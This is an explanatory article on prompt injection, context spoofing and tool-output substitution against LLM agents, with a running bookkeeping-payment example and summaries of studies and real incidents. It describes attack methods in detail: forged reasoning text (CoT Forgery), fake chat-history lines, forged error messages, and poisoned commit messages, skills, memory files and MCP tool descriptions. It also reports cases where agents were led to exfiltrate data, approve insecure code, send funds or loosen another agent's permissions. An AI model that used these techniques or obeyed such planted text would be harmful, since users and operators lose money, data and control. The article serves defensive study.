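# Context spoofing and tool-output substitution as attacks on LLM agents

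## How an agent reads, calls tools and can be misled

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads its input, requests an action such as a web search or a bank transfer, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. People now use agents to write software, answer email, book travel and move money. Apart from what the model learned in training, its only information about the task comes from its input, and strangers write much of that input. It includes web pages, emails, shared files and results from outside services, any of which can affect what the agent does next.

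In context spoofing, an attacker writes text that appears to have more authority than it does, or a different origin. For example, a model may mistake a paragraph on a web page for a message from its user. In tool-output substitution, the agent receives a different result from the one the genuine tool would have returned, and may then reason correctly from a false value. Both attacks are closely related to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read.

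### The agent loop

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The agent has separate tools for reading email, looking up a supplier's bank account in the firm's records, and sending payments. The bookkeeper doesn't specify the amount or the account, so the agent has to find both.

The model at the centre cannot open an email or send money. It can only write text, and ordinary software around it, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a competing kit, describes nearly the same cycle. For the invoice it would go like this:

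1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step. Here that means standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools and the bookkeeper's request. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the email tool and gives the search terms.
2. The harness runs the call and appends the output, the supplier's email with its invoice, to the context. It sends the whole context back to the model, which finds the supplier's name and the amount due and asks for the account lookup.
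3. The harness runs the lookup and appends the account number. The model now asks for a payment of that amount to that account.
4. The harness sends the payment, perhaps after asking a person to confirm, and appends the receipt. The model has nothing left to call, so it writes a message to the bookkeeper and the loop ends.

Within a task, the model carries information from one step to the next only through the context. Codex sends the full history with every request, and each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A false line that arrives with the email at step 2 is therefore still there at step 3, when the model picks the payee, and remains there for the bookkeeper's later requests in the same conversation. Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, so the line can stay in the context for a long time. When the context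 nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not include the false line.

This division of labour also means that the model can only propose tool calls. Anthropic's kit lets developers intercept, change or block a call before it runs. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal where the tool's result would have gone.

### Roles, tool descriptions, memory and MCP

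Each message in the context has a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists five: system (messages from OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (the output of a program). The role records where a message came from and determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict, with system above developer and developer above user. By default, tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. The model should therefore not follow instructions on a web page unless someone with authority has told it to.

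Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, contains almost the same rule. It classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs", and the model is meant to treat instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account without simply carrying them out. Harnesses vary in how faithfully they assign roles.

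Both rules cover instructions, and the two companies could hardly be as strict about facts. Anthropic allows that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and an agent that doubted every account number in its own firm's records could not make payments. Tool-output substitution exploits this mostly sensible trust, so a model can follow the ranking of roles exactly and still send money to the wrong account.

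The model learns which tools it has from tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, its purpose in plain language and the arguments it takes. Whoever writes the tool usually writes the description too, so the description is also outside text that can influence what the agent does. Memory is what the harness saves from one session and puts back into the context of a later one, for example a note that the bookkeeper likes to pay invoices on Fridays.

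Many tools run outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. It lets an agent ask a separate program, called an MCP server, what tools it offers, then call those tools and receive the server's responses. More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project, according to its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. Developers download its software kits over 700 million times a month, nearly eight times as often as a year earlier, according to Anthropic figures that Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*.

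The main security concern with an MCP server is that its operator controls both the description the model reads before calling a tool and the output it reads afterwards. The server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. In Codex, the sandbox Bolin describes covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and MCP servers have to supply their own safeguards.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

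Before the model reads the context, software converts it into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and joins all the messages into a single stream rather than a separate channel for each role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains how a formatting scheme called a chat template marks who wrote each message. The template puts special tokens at the edges of the message, with a word such as "user" or "tool" next to them. Outside text cannot contain a special token, because if an email includes characters that spell one out, the software turns them into ordinary tokens.

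The stream therefore contains a reliable record of each message's origin, and a very small network could read it by finding the last special token and checking the word beside it. A large model need not work this way. Its sense of roles comes from training examples in which style, layout and true origin nearly always agreed, and Edelman and colleagues found that current models often rely on style and layout. Attackers can look for cases where this learned way of separating speakers fails.

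Even perfect tracking of roles would leave a second difficulty, which security engineers usually explain by comparison with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types into a name field between two quotation marks, a visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can end the name early, and the database will run the rest. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old and has a proper solution, the parameterized query. The program submits the command with a blank where the name should go. The structure of the command is fixed before the name arrives, so the database can only treat what the visitor typed as a name.

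The defense against SQL injection depends on SQL having a formal grammar, which lets a parser tell an operation from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The sentence "please send the balance to the account below" is an attempt to give orders if it appears in a stranger's email, an example if it appears in a training manual, and part of the information the agent went to fetch if it appears in an invoice. A parser could not tell these cases apart, because the wording is identical in all of them.

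A designer also can't solve the problem by forbidding anything an agent reads from influencing what it does. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks tailored to the agent's task, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do what Alice asked in her email. If the agent treats the email as inert data, it has nothing to do. The invoice is a milder case. The bookkeeper left the sum open, so the agent has to take it from the invoice, but the invoice must not be able to make the agent send a second payment somewhere else.

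The comparison with SQL injection is as old as the attack's popular name. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a sentence inside a text to be translated could make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandon the translation. The next day the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection. A Twitter user had used the term that May, but Willison's post popularized it. He also hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, with a model that would accept instructions through one parameter and data through another. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post calling the two-parameter idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture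 of language models.

In those early examples the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the application can leave instructions where the model will later retrieve them, on a web page, in an email or in a code library, and wait for somebody else's request to bring them in. The paper called this indirect prompt injection and tested it on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to the human reader. The paper also pointed out that an injection copied into memory will outlast the session, and it compared letting a model process such untrusted text to running arbitrary code.

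Opinions differ a little on how permanent the weakness is. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" and sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of older security writing, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Narisetty and colleagues go further and hold that the separation between instructions and data cannot be enforced inside the model, so it has to be enforced outside. The measurements they cite, by Zverev and colleagues, show only that current models keep no usable separation and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably gives them one, so a future design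 might still manage it. Both positions have much the same practical implications for anyone deploying an agent today.

### Two attacks and how they differ

An ordinary indirect prompt injection can work without any false information. For example, an email correctly identified as coming from a stranger may contain an instruction to the agent, and the attack works if the model follows it.

In context spoofing, the attacker also disguises where text comes from. The forged text may be a message, such as a passage in a web page laid out to look like a new request from the user. Edelman and colleagues observe that many injections try to get the model to ignore the ranking of roles, whereas a forged user message relies on the model respecting it. The forged text may also be a record that contains no instructions, such as a log entry or a note of permission. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents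 handle authorization, models acted on forged authentication headers and permission lines in 25 of 300 runs.

In tool-output substitution, the content is false. The text still arrives as tool output, under the right role, and may be only a number, but it differs from what the genuine tool would have returned.

| Attack | Does the attacker's text carry an instruction? | Is its origin or its content false? |
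|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indirect prompt injection | Yes | Neither needs to be |
| Context spoofing with a forged message | Yes | Origin |
| Context spoofing with a forged record | No | Origin, and usually content |
| Tool-output substitution | It need not | Content |

The rows overlap in practice. For example, a substituted result arguably has a false origin too, since the agent credits it to a tool that never produced it. A workable test is whether a tool working correctly would have returned the text. An email reader that returns a forged approval is working correctly, because the attacker did write those words in that email. But if an account lookup returns the attacker's number instead of the one on file, something has interfered with the lookup.

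An attacker can also use substitution to deliver an ordinary injection. Weng and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The attacker hijacks the tool that reads the bill, or alters the bill on its way to the agent, and adds a request to send the same amount to another account as a service charge.

The same notation can describe both injection and substitution. The agent's next action is $a_t = \pi(q, C_t)$, where $q$ is the user's request, $C_t$ is the list of context items read so far and $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing an action. An injection adds a payload $p$ to one item, changing $c_j$ to $c_j \oplus p$. It succeeds if the resulting action is not equivalent to the one the agent would otherwise have taken. Substitution in general differs only in that the attacker may replace $c_j$ outright, in which case a filter that looks for an added $p$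 will find nothing.

Changing the supplier's account number in the firm's own records falls just outside the definition, because the genuine tool then returns the wrong number. The agent sees what it would have seen under substitution, but a check that the result came from the lookup tool would pass.

The bookkeeper's agent is open to all of this. Three attacks on it will serve as the standard cases:

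- The invoice contains a line telling whoever processes it to send a further payment to a second account.
- The email with the invoice includes a block of text, laid out like one of the harness's own records, stating that the bookkeeper has approved payment to a new account.
- The lookup tool returns the attacker's account number where the supplier's should be, in the usual format and with no other change.

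A model that respects roles has grounds to refuse the first, since an invoice has no authority to order payments. To resist the second, it must detect that the approval arrived inside an email. In the third, there is very little to detect. The invoice may well print the supplier's true account number, and the mismatch with the lookup would then be a clue. But firms keep their own records of bank details because invoices are easy to forge, so a sensible agent would use the account number from the lookup.

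All three end in a call to the payment tool, which the job requires anyway, so a list of permitted tools doesn't stop them. Weng and colleagues show this failure in a defence called ToolFilter, which allowed the payment tool because the user's request required sending money, and so let the attacker's transfer through.

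## Listing what enters the context and who can write it

The bookkeeper's agent can't do without its payment tool, so protecting it has to begin with the text that leads up to a payment. The first step is to list every source of that text. For each one the defender records four things:

- who can write it, including people whose words get into it indirectly
- the role under which it enters the context
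- how long it persists
- which tool calls it can influence

Text stays in the context until the harness drops it, so the last entry depends mostly on timing. For the payment agent, the list might look like this, though roles vary between harnesses and a defender would have to check them in the actual harness.

| Source | Who can write it | Role | How long it persists | Calls it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
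| Standing instructions | The developer | System or developer | Every session | All |
| Descriptions of the three tools | Whoever supplies each tool | Often system | While the tool stays connected | All |
| The request | The bookkeeper | User | The conversation | All |
| Notes in memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | System or user | Every later session | All |
| File names, date and other details of the computer | Anyone who can get a file into the agent's folder | System or user | While the file is there | All |
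| Email and invoice | Anyone who knows the firm's address | Tool | The conversation | Account lookup, payment |
| Account lookup result | Staff who keep the records, the operator of the lookup tool, anyone on the path between | Tool | The conversation | Payment |
| Payment receipt | The payment service | Tool | The conversation | Later payments |

Every row can influence a payment, so the last column does little to rank the risks. A more useful approach is to look for sources that strangers can write to and that also have a high role or persist for a long time. Anyone can send an email, but it has the lowest role and is gone when the conversation ends. Memory is less private than it looks, because the agent writes its notes from what it reads. A line in a supplier's email can end up in memory and return next month under a higher role.

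### Twelve harnesses and 282 sources

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, made lists of this kind for 12 widely used harnesses, most of them for programming. They include Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agents Cline and OpenClaw. The study treats each source as a triple

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ is the role and $\sigma_k$ is the scope. Scope has three values. Session text lasts for one run of the agent, project text loads whenever the agent works in a particular folder, and user text loads for everything that person does with the agent. Scopes have an order, as roles do, with $\sigma_{\text{user}} > \sigma_{\text{project}} > \sigma_{\text{session}}$.

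Context privilege escalation occurs when content from a source $S_j$ that the attacker controls appears, unchanged or nearly unchanged, in a more privileged source $S_k$. If $\rho_j < \rho_k$, the text has risen to a higher role. If $\sigma_j < \sigma_k$, it has spread to a longer-lived scope. For example, text in an invoice may cause the payment agent to save a note about the supplier's new bank account. The text then escalates in both ways, since the note returns in every later session, perhaps under the system role. A model that respects roles then has difficulty rejecting the note, because the harness presents the attacker's words under a role the model is supposed to obey.

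Li and colleagues built a program called CORA to find the sources. A language model reads the harness's source code and proposes candidates. CORA then plants a random string, called a canary, in each candidate and records what the harness sends to the model. The string's position in that request shows the source's role. To determine the scope, CORA starts the harness twice in one folder and once in another. If the string appears all three times, the source has user scope. If it appears only in the two runs in the first folder, the source has project scope. A defender could use the same method to check a list made by hand.

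CORA proposed 463 sources and confirmed 282 of them, between 15 and 41 per harness. It dropped 161 others, mostly because an attacker could not put free text into them, and failed to set up a test for the remaining 20. Of the confirmed sources, 183 (65%) enter under the system role and only 30 (11%) as tool output. By scope, 181 belong to the project, 74 to the user and 27 to the session. Configuration files account for 97, skills, MCP servers and other outside components for 79, memory and instruction files for 68, and details of the computer or the current run for 38. (A skill is a short file of instructions for a particular kind of task.)

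Harnesses also assign different roles to the same text. Codex and Claude Code put the file of instructions that a project's maintainers leave for agents under the user role, while Cline, OpenClaw and four others put it under the system role. A team that changes harness may therefore unknowingly move a file that any contributor can edit from the user role to the system role.

Li and colleagues describe all 282 sources as vulnerable, which slightly overstates the result. The canary test shows that text in a source reaches the model, but a stranger can't write directly to a source such as a configuration file in the user's home folder, and must first get the agent to do it. A separate test measured how often that works. CORA paired lower sources with higher ones to produce 1,761 possible routes, of which 940 raise the role, 640 extend the scope and 181 do both. For each route, it placed an instruction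 in the lower source telling the agent to copy some text into the higher one. It then deleted that instruction, restarted the agent with an unrelated request, and looked for a harmless sign that the agent had followed the copied text.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the copied text reached the model on 1,315 routes, about three-quarters of the total, and the agent followed it on 1,034, or 59% of the total. Results with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini were almost the same. In Claude Code, the agent followed the text on 38 of 51 routes with GPT-5.5 and on 31 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are shares of routes, so they don't measure the chance that an attack on a particular user succeeds. CORA used one simple template for its instructions, and a human attacker would probably do better, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

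### File names, commit messages and other unexpected sources

The study sorts the weaknesses it found into 16 attack vectors in three groups. Seven vectors concern where a harness looks for text, two concern the markup around the text, and seven concern the rules for choosing, replacing and reloading the text.

Gemini CLI, Cline and Alibaba's Qwen Code put a listing of the working folder into the context under the user role. Anyone who names a file in a package that the agent downloads can therefore get text into the model's context, even if nobody opens the file. When Claude Code starts, it runs several commands in the version-control program Git and places the results under the system role. The results include the subject lines of the five latest commit messages, which are notes that programmers attach to their changes. A contributor can submit harmless code and put the attack in the subject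 line. In the demonstration, GitHub's default view cut off the subject line before the suspicious part.

Memory files can also be in folders that users don't think to check. Codex and Claude Code search upwards from the folder where they start, and Gemini CLI also searches downwards through up to 200 folders. Claude Code loads a memory file from any folder where it touches a file. Li and colleagues imagined a careful user who checks the obvious memory files in an unfamiliar project and then runs Gemini CLI in a sandbox. Another memory file, hidden among what looked like build products, still entered the context. It got the agent to save a note to the user's global memory with a built-in tool that the sandbox did not restrict, and the note then applied to every other project. The other vectors in this group are memory files specific to one harness, memory files that import other files, and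 the search for skills at launch and during a run.

One of the two markup vectors is forging the plain-text tags that harnesses use to separate parts of the context. The other is getting the model to output text that the harness mistakes for a tool call. Cline works with models from many companies and reads tool calls from the ordinary text of the model's reply. In the demonstration, a maintainer warned the agent that a bug report might contain an injection and asked it to print any it found. The model recognized the injection and printed it. Cline then treated the printed text as a tool call and wrote two files, one of which turned off later approval requests.

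The clearest example among the rules for assembling context is a special file in Codex that replaces a project's normal instructions if both are present. Li and colleagues set up Codex to review code contributions automatically and submitted a change with a serious security hole. Codex reported the hole and refused to merge the code, but when the change also included the replacement file, it found nothing wrong and approved it. Other vectors in this group exploit priorities between skill folders, skills with the same name, commands embedded in skills or code comments, memory that reloads during a session, and built-in tools that work outside the sandbox. The last vector is an agent's ability to edit its own configuration, which 10 of the 12 harnesses allowed without approval in their most autonomous mode.

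Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions with mitigations. Li and colleagues also propose that each vendor publish a context manifest listing every source with its role, scope and loading rules. The proposal is modeled on the software bill of materials, in which a supplier lists a program's components. A manifest would supply two of the four columns in the payment table, but the defender would still have to work out who can write each source and what it can affect.

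### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker may write content that the agent reads, build a tool or server that it uses, sit on the path between the agent and its tools or model, or have write access to its memory. Real attackers have used all four positions.

People can add text to an agent's context without access to the agent if they can write somewhere it reads. Cline was the victim in the best-documented case. Its *Post-mortem* explains that in December 2025 the project added an automatic workflow in which Claude read each new issue, a bug report or request that anyone with a GitHub account can file. Claude could also run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, so a stranger's words appeared among the maintainers' instructions rather than as tool output.

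Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that he tested it on a copy of the project and Claude ran the planted command every time. The workflow had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly releases, so an attacker could move from one to the other and steal the publishing credentials. Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February somebody used the credential that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed up for about eight hours and did little harm, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program.

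The theft was real, and there is good but not conclusive evidence that it began with an issue title. Khan thought the issue workflow was the most obvious way in but wasn't sure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, attributes the theft with high confidence to someone who found Khan's public test repository and used an issue title to steal the credentials on 27 January. A source list would have shown the problem in a single row, with anyone on GitHub as the writer and any shell command as the call. Cline later called the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Others are likely to try similar attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents.

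A tool's author is better placed to attack an agent. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server whose only tool supplied a fact of the day. The user approved that tool when its description was harmless. The next time the second server started, it replaced the description with one containing instructions about sending WhatsApp messages, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number without ever calling the fact tool. The payment table lists "all" against tool descriptions because a description can affect calls to somebody else's tool.

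Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server, using only a WhatsApp message sent to the victim. The attack worked, but it leaked contacts instead of message history and took more effort to get right. One explanation they offer is that models give tool outputs less weight than tool descriptions, which would mean that the role column does make some difference in practice.

A real case came in September 2025, with an MCP server called postmark-mcp that used the name of the email company Postmark. Postmark, which had nothing to do with it, said the server's author built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue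 Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that Koi Security, which exposed it, had found the first malicious MCP server in real use. A server's code can copy an email after the model has made a proper call, so a list of text sources can show who runs the server but not what the server does.

The most studied example of the position in between is the relay, also called a router. Many developers reach models through a relay because it's cheaper or offers several companies' models in one place. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the model's provider, so every prompt, reply, tool input and tool output passes through it in plain text. The agent can't tell a genuine reply from a substitute. Although the relay stands between the harness and the model, the harness sends it the tool outputs with the rest of the context,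 so the relay could replace an account number just as well as someone next to the lookup tool.

Some relays do attack their customers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 relays, in which 9 injected malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. In *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays and found no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses, although four relays in the first round, and none in the second, returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sent a fixed set of harmless, standalone requests, and they point out that a relay might attack only when it sees credentials, working tools or a longer conversation. Both studies examined what relays returned, so neither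 shows how often relays alter tool outputs on the way to the model.

Other software can also get between the user and the agent. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and have it read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. The extension has to be able to run a script on Claude's website, according to The Hacker News (2026), and in the default mode the user still sees an approval box. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the attack works because Claude for Chrome waits for a click without checking that a person made it. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes BragJack, which extended the threat to agents in several browsers, including Edge and Opera Neon. Both cases were research, not attacks on real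 users, but they suggest that a source list naming only "the bookkeeper" as able to write the request may be incomplete.

Companies have already tried to use the fourth position, writing to memory, for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links contain a prompt for the user's assistant. Besides requesting a summary, the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction. The security firm Forcepoint has also described hidden web text that an agent stores as a fact and trusts weeks later in an unrelated task, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

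### What a list of sources misses

Vendors typically don't document which details of the computer their harnesses collect. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours finding the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. CORA then missed 2 of the 30 in Codex and 4 of the 42 in Gemini CLI. It also wrongly dismissed five sources as unable to carry an instruction, including a language setting that the programming agent Aider passed to the model with very little checking. Even a careful list therefore probably omits a few sources, and an update to the harness can make it wrong.

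The other difficulty is that agents pick up new sources while they work. Developers of ordinary software list its libraries before anyone installs it, so a security team can check each one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on what agents load at run time, that an agent's dependencies have no such fixed list because the agent chooses them as it reasons. Their example is a travel agent that searches for hotels, finds a blog post promising a discount, and downloads the program the post recommends, which nobody could have listed in advance.

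Some harnesses are designed to load new skills during a task. OpenClaw and the similar Hermes Agent can find skills online and install them. Claude Code loads skills from folders it visits. In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asked Claude Code to build a website like one she admired. It downloaded the site's source files, and as soon as it read one, the harness loaded a skill hidden beside that file. The model judged the skill relevant and used it. A command embedded in the skill then ran on her computer without asking for her permission, because she had already approved the programs the command used. The harness loads such skills automatically, but the model doesn't always choose to use them, so the attack would sometimes fail.

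A list made for one agent can also omit a second agent on the same computer. In another demonstration, a commit message led Claude Code to add a comment to a program file. Aider, the second agent, was watching the folder for comments addressed to it. It mistook this one for a request from the user and loosened Claude Code's permissions.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, keeps one list for agents and another for MCP. The MCP list, still in beta, helps find gaps of this kind. It includes "shadow" MCP servers, which staff set up for an experiment without approval, and contexts shared so widely that text from one user or task reaches another. The entry on tool poisoning covers a tool's outputs as well as the tool itself, so it includes tool-output substitution. Most of the remaining entries concern credentials, excessive permissions, compromised software components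 and missing logs, which a list of text sources would not reveal.

A defender can deal with some of this by adding a row for "anything the agent may install or discover", with "anyone" as its writer and every available tool call in the last column. If that row looks unacceptable, the defender can turn discovery off. The payment agent would lose almost nothing because it needs only three tools, but a programming agent that works mostly in other people's code would lose a good deal more.

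## How forged context passes for an instruction or a record

The supplier's email reaches the payment agent as tool output, and whoever wrote it can't change that role. But the writer can make part of the email look as if it came from another source, such as the bookkeeper, the harness, a tool reporting a fault or the agent's own past work. The attack works if the model judges where that text came from by how it looks.

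### Text that sounds like the user or the model

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and the chat template gives this reasoning its own role. A model normally acts on its own conclusions without rechecking them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) exploited this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* with an attack called CoT Forgery. The attacker has a second model write a paragraph in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a forbidden request is allowed, and then puts the paragraph in a user message or on a web page.

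The researchers first tested the forgery in ordinary chat, with 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. Without the forgery, the models complied with at most 4% of requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%.

In the agent test, the model had a command shell and a file of secrets, and the user asked it to summarize a Wikipedia page. Hidden text on the page told it to upload the file. Across 100 pages, this plain injection led to an attempted upload in 0–2% of runs for most models and 26% for gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

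The quality of the argument hardly affected whether a forgery worked. Forgeries that gave absurd grounds, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. Style had a much larger effect: when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target's habits of phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%.

To find out what was happening inside the models, Ye and colleagues built role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations at one token and estimates which role the model assigns to it. Ordinary conversations are poor training material, because user messages both carry the user tag and sound like users, and a probe might learn only the sound. So the researchers took web text that wasn't dialogue and wrapped each passage in five different roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant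 and tool. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the measure of how far the model treats it as its own reasoning is

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

and Userness and Toolness work the same way.

The researchers then used the probes to compare the effects of style and tags, and found that the internal reading followed style when the two disagreed. In a short conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text. The researchers also put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested them on four models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). The messages still averaged 76–88% Userness, and Toolness never passed 20%.

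It also predicted, before the model generated any text, whether an attack would succeed. Across 626 chat attacks, half of them reworded, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. For agents, the researchers wrapped one fixed upload command in 212 different templates and ran 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

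Ye and colleagues conclude that models infer who is speaking from cues an attacker can copy, and that their current resistance to injection comes mostly from memorizing known attacks. They expect further training to teach models to spot CoT Forgery, but they think each new form of forgery will need its own training. They also note that a model trained to give less weight to text resembling reasoning must give less weight to its own reasoning too. CoT Forgery worked on three models from other companies (GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2) in 74–92% of cases. The probe results come from open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and much stronger models have come out since.

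### Does role confusion cause the failure?

The rewording experiment is good evidence that style matters, but it is less certain that the probes measure why. *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the causal claim is harder to establish than the paper suggests. A reply from the paper's side partly agreed, conceding that rewording a forgery changes many things at once, so something other than perceived role could explain the drop. The reply also accepted that CoTness predicts little among forgeries of the same style. The rise from 9% to 90% may therefore be due in large part to mixing two groups with success rates of 61% and 10%. The agent experiment gives clearer evidence, since the command stayed the same and Userness still predicted success after controlling for the role each template claimed. A second post,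 *steering role confusion*, raises the similar possibility that the probes track something that accompanies the change in perception without causing it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* tested whether two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, could tell who had sent a piece of text. In 1,000 conversations, the user quoted text that an attacker had planted in a tool output and asked the model a version of "did I send this?" Both models attributed the text to the user every time, a clear case of role confusion, and the researchers' probes flagged every injection. When the researchers added a prefix to the injection, Gemma never made the mistake and Qwen made it in 25% of cases, but the probes still flagged every injection. A probe can therefore detect injections reliably and still disagree with the model's own account of who sent the text.

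*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reported weaker detection results. It adapted the probes to measure how strongly untrusted text registered as a system message, and they scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model may also encode the presence of an attack internally and comply anyway. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models a fixed system role and 300 queries, some of which tried to make them abandon that role. In Qwen3-4B, the main model studied, a probe could detect an attack from the early layers. Yet interventions on the model's internal state before layer 19 had almost no effect on compliance, and the effect peaked at layer 24.

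This dispute mainly affects which remedy a defender should choose. A probe that only correlates with successful attacks could still help detect them, but retraining a model until the probe reads correctly might not stop them.

### Copying the markup

An attacker can also copy the labels themselves. Some of the 212 templates that Ye and colleagues tested stated that the next passage came from the user, and others used message headers from a different model's chat format. Templates that labeled text as the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. A plain-text label moved the model's internal reading in the same direction as a genuine tag.

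Applications often add their own markup, which is less well protected. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency, stores its conversation history as lines of plain text, each with a time, a short identifier and a speaker's name. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues put several such lines into a single message on the chat service Discord. The lines appeared to show an administrator ordering the agent to send all transfers to one address, the agent agreeing, and an example of such a transfer, and the message ended with a question about flowers.

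The agent answered the question about flowers and stored everything. Later a user on X asked it to send a small sum to a different address, and it sent the money to the attacker's address instead (on a test network). The stored history did not distinguish lines the software had written from lines inside someone's message, and the agent used the same memory on both platforms.

### False errors and redirected tools

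Agents are supposed to recover from errors. If a file is missing or a tool needs another argument, a useful agent tries something that wasn't in its plan. An attacker can exploit this with a forged error message. For instance, an attacker who has compromised a lookup tool could use it to tell the payment agent that the supplier's record will stay locked until the agent makes a small verification payment.

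Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, measured this along with 11 other kinds of attack. They altered 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers to make 405 malicious ones. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals, such as stopping a process or changing stored data, to create 2,000 attack instances. The agents called real tools over MCP, and the researchers then checked the workspace to see whether the attacker's goal was met.

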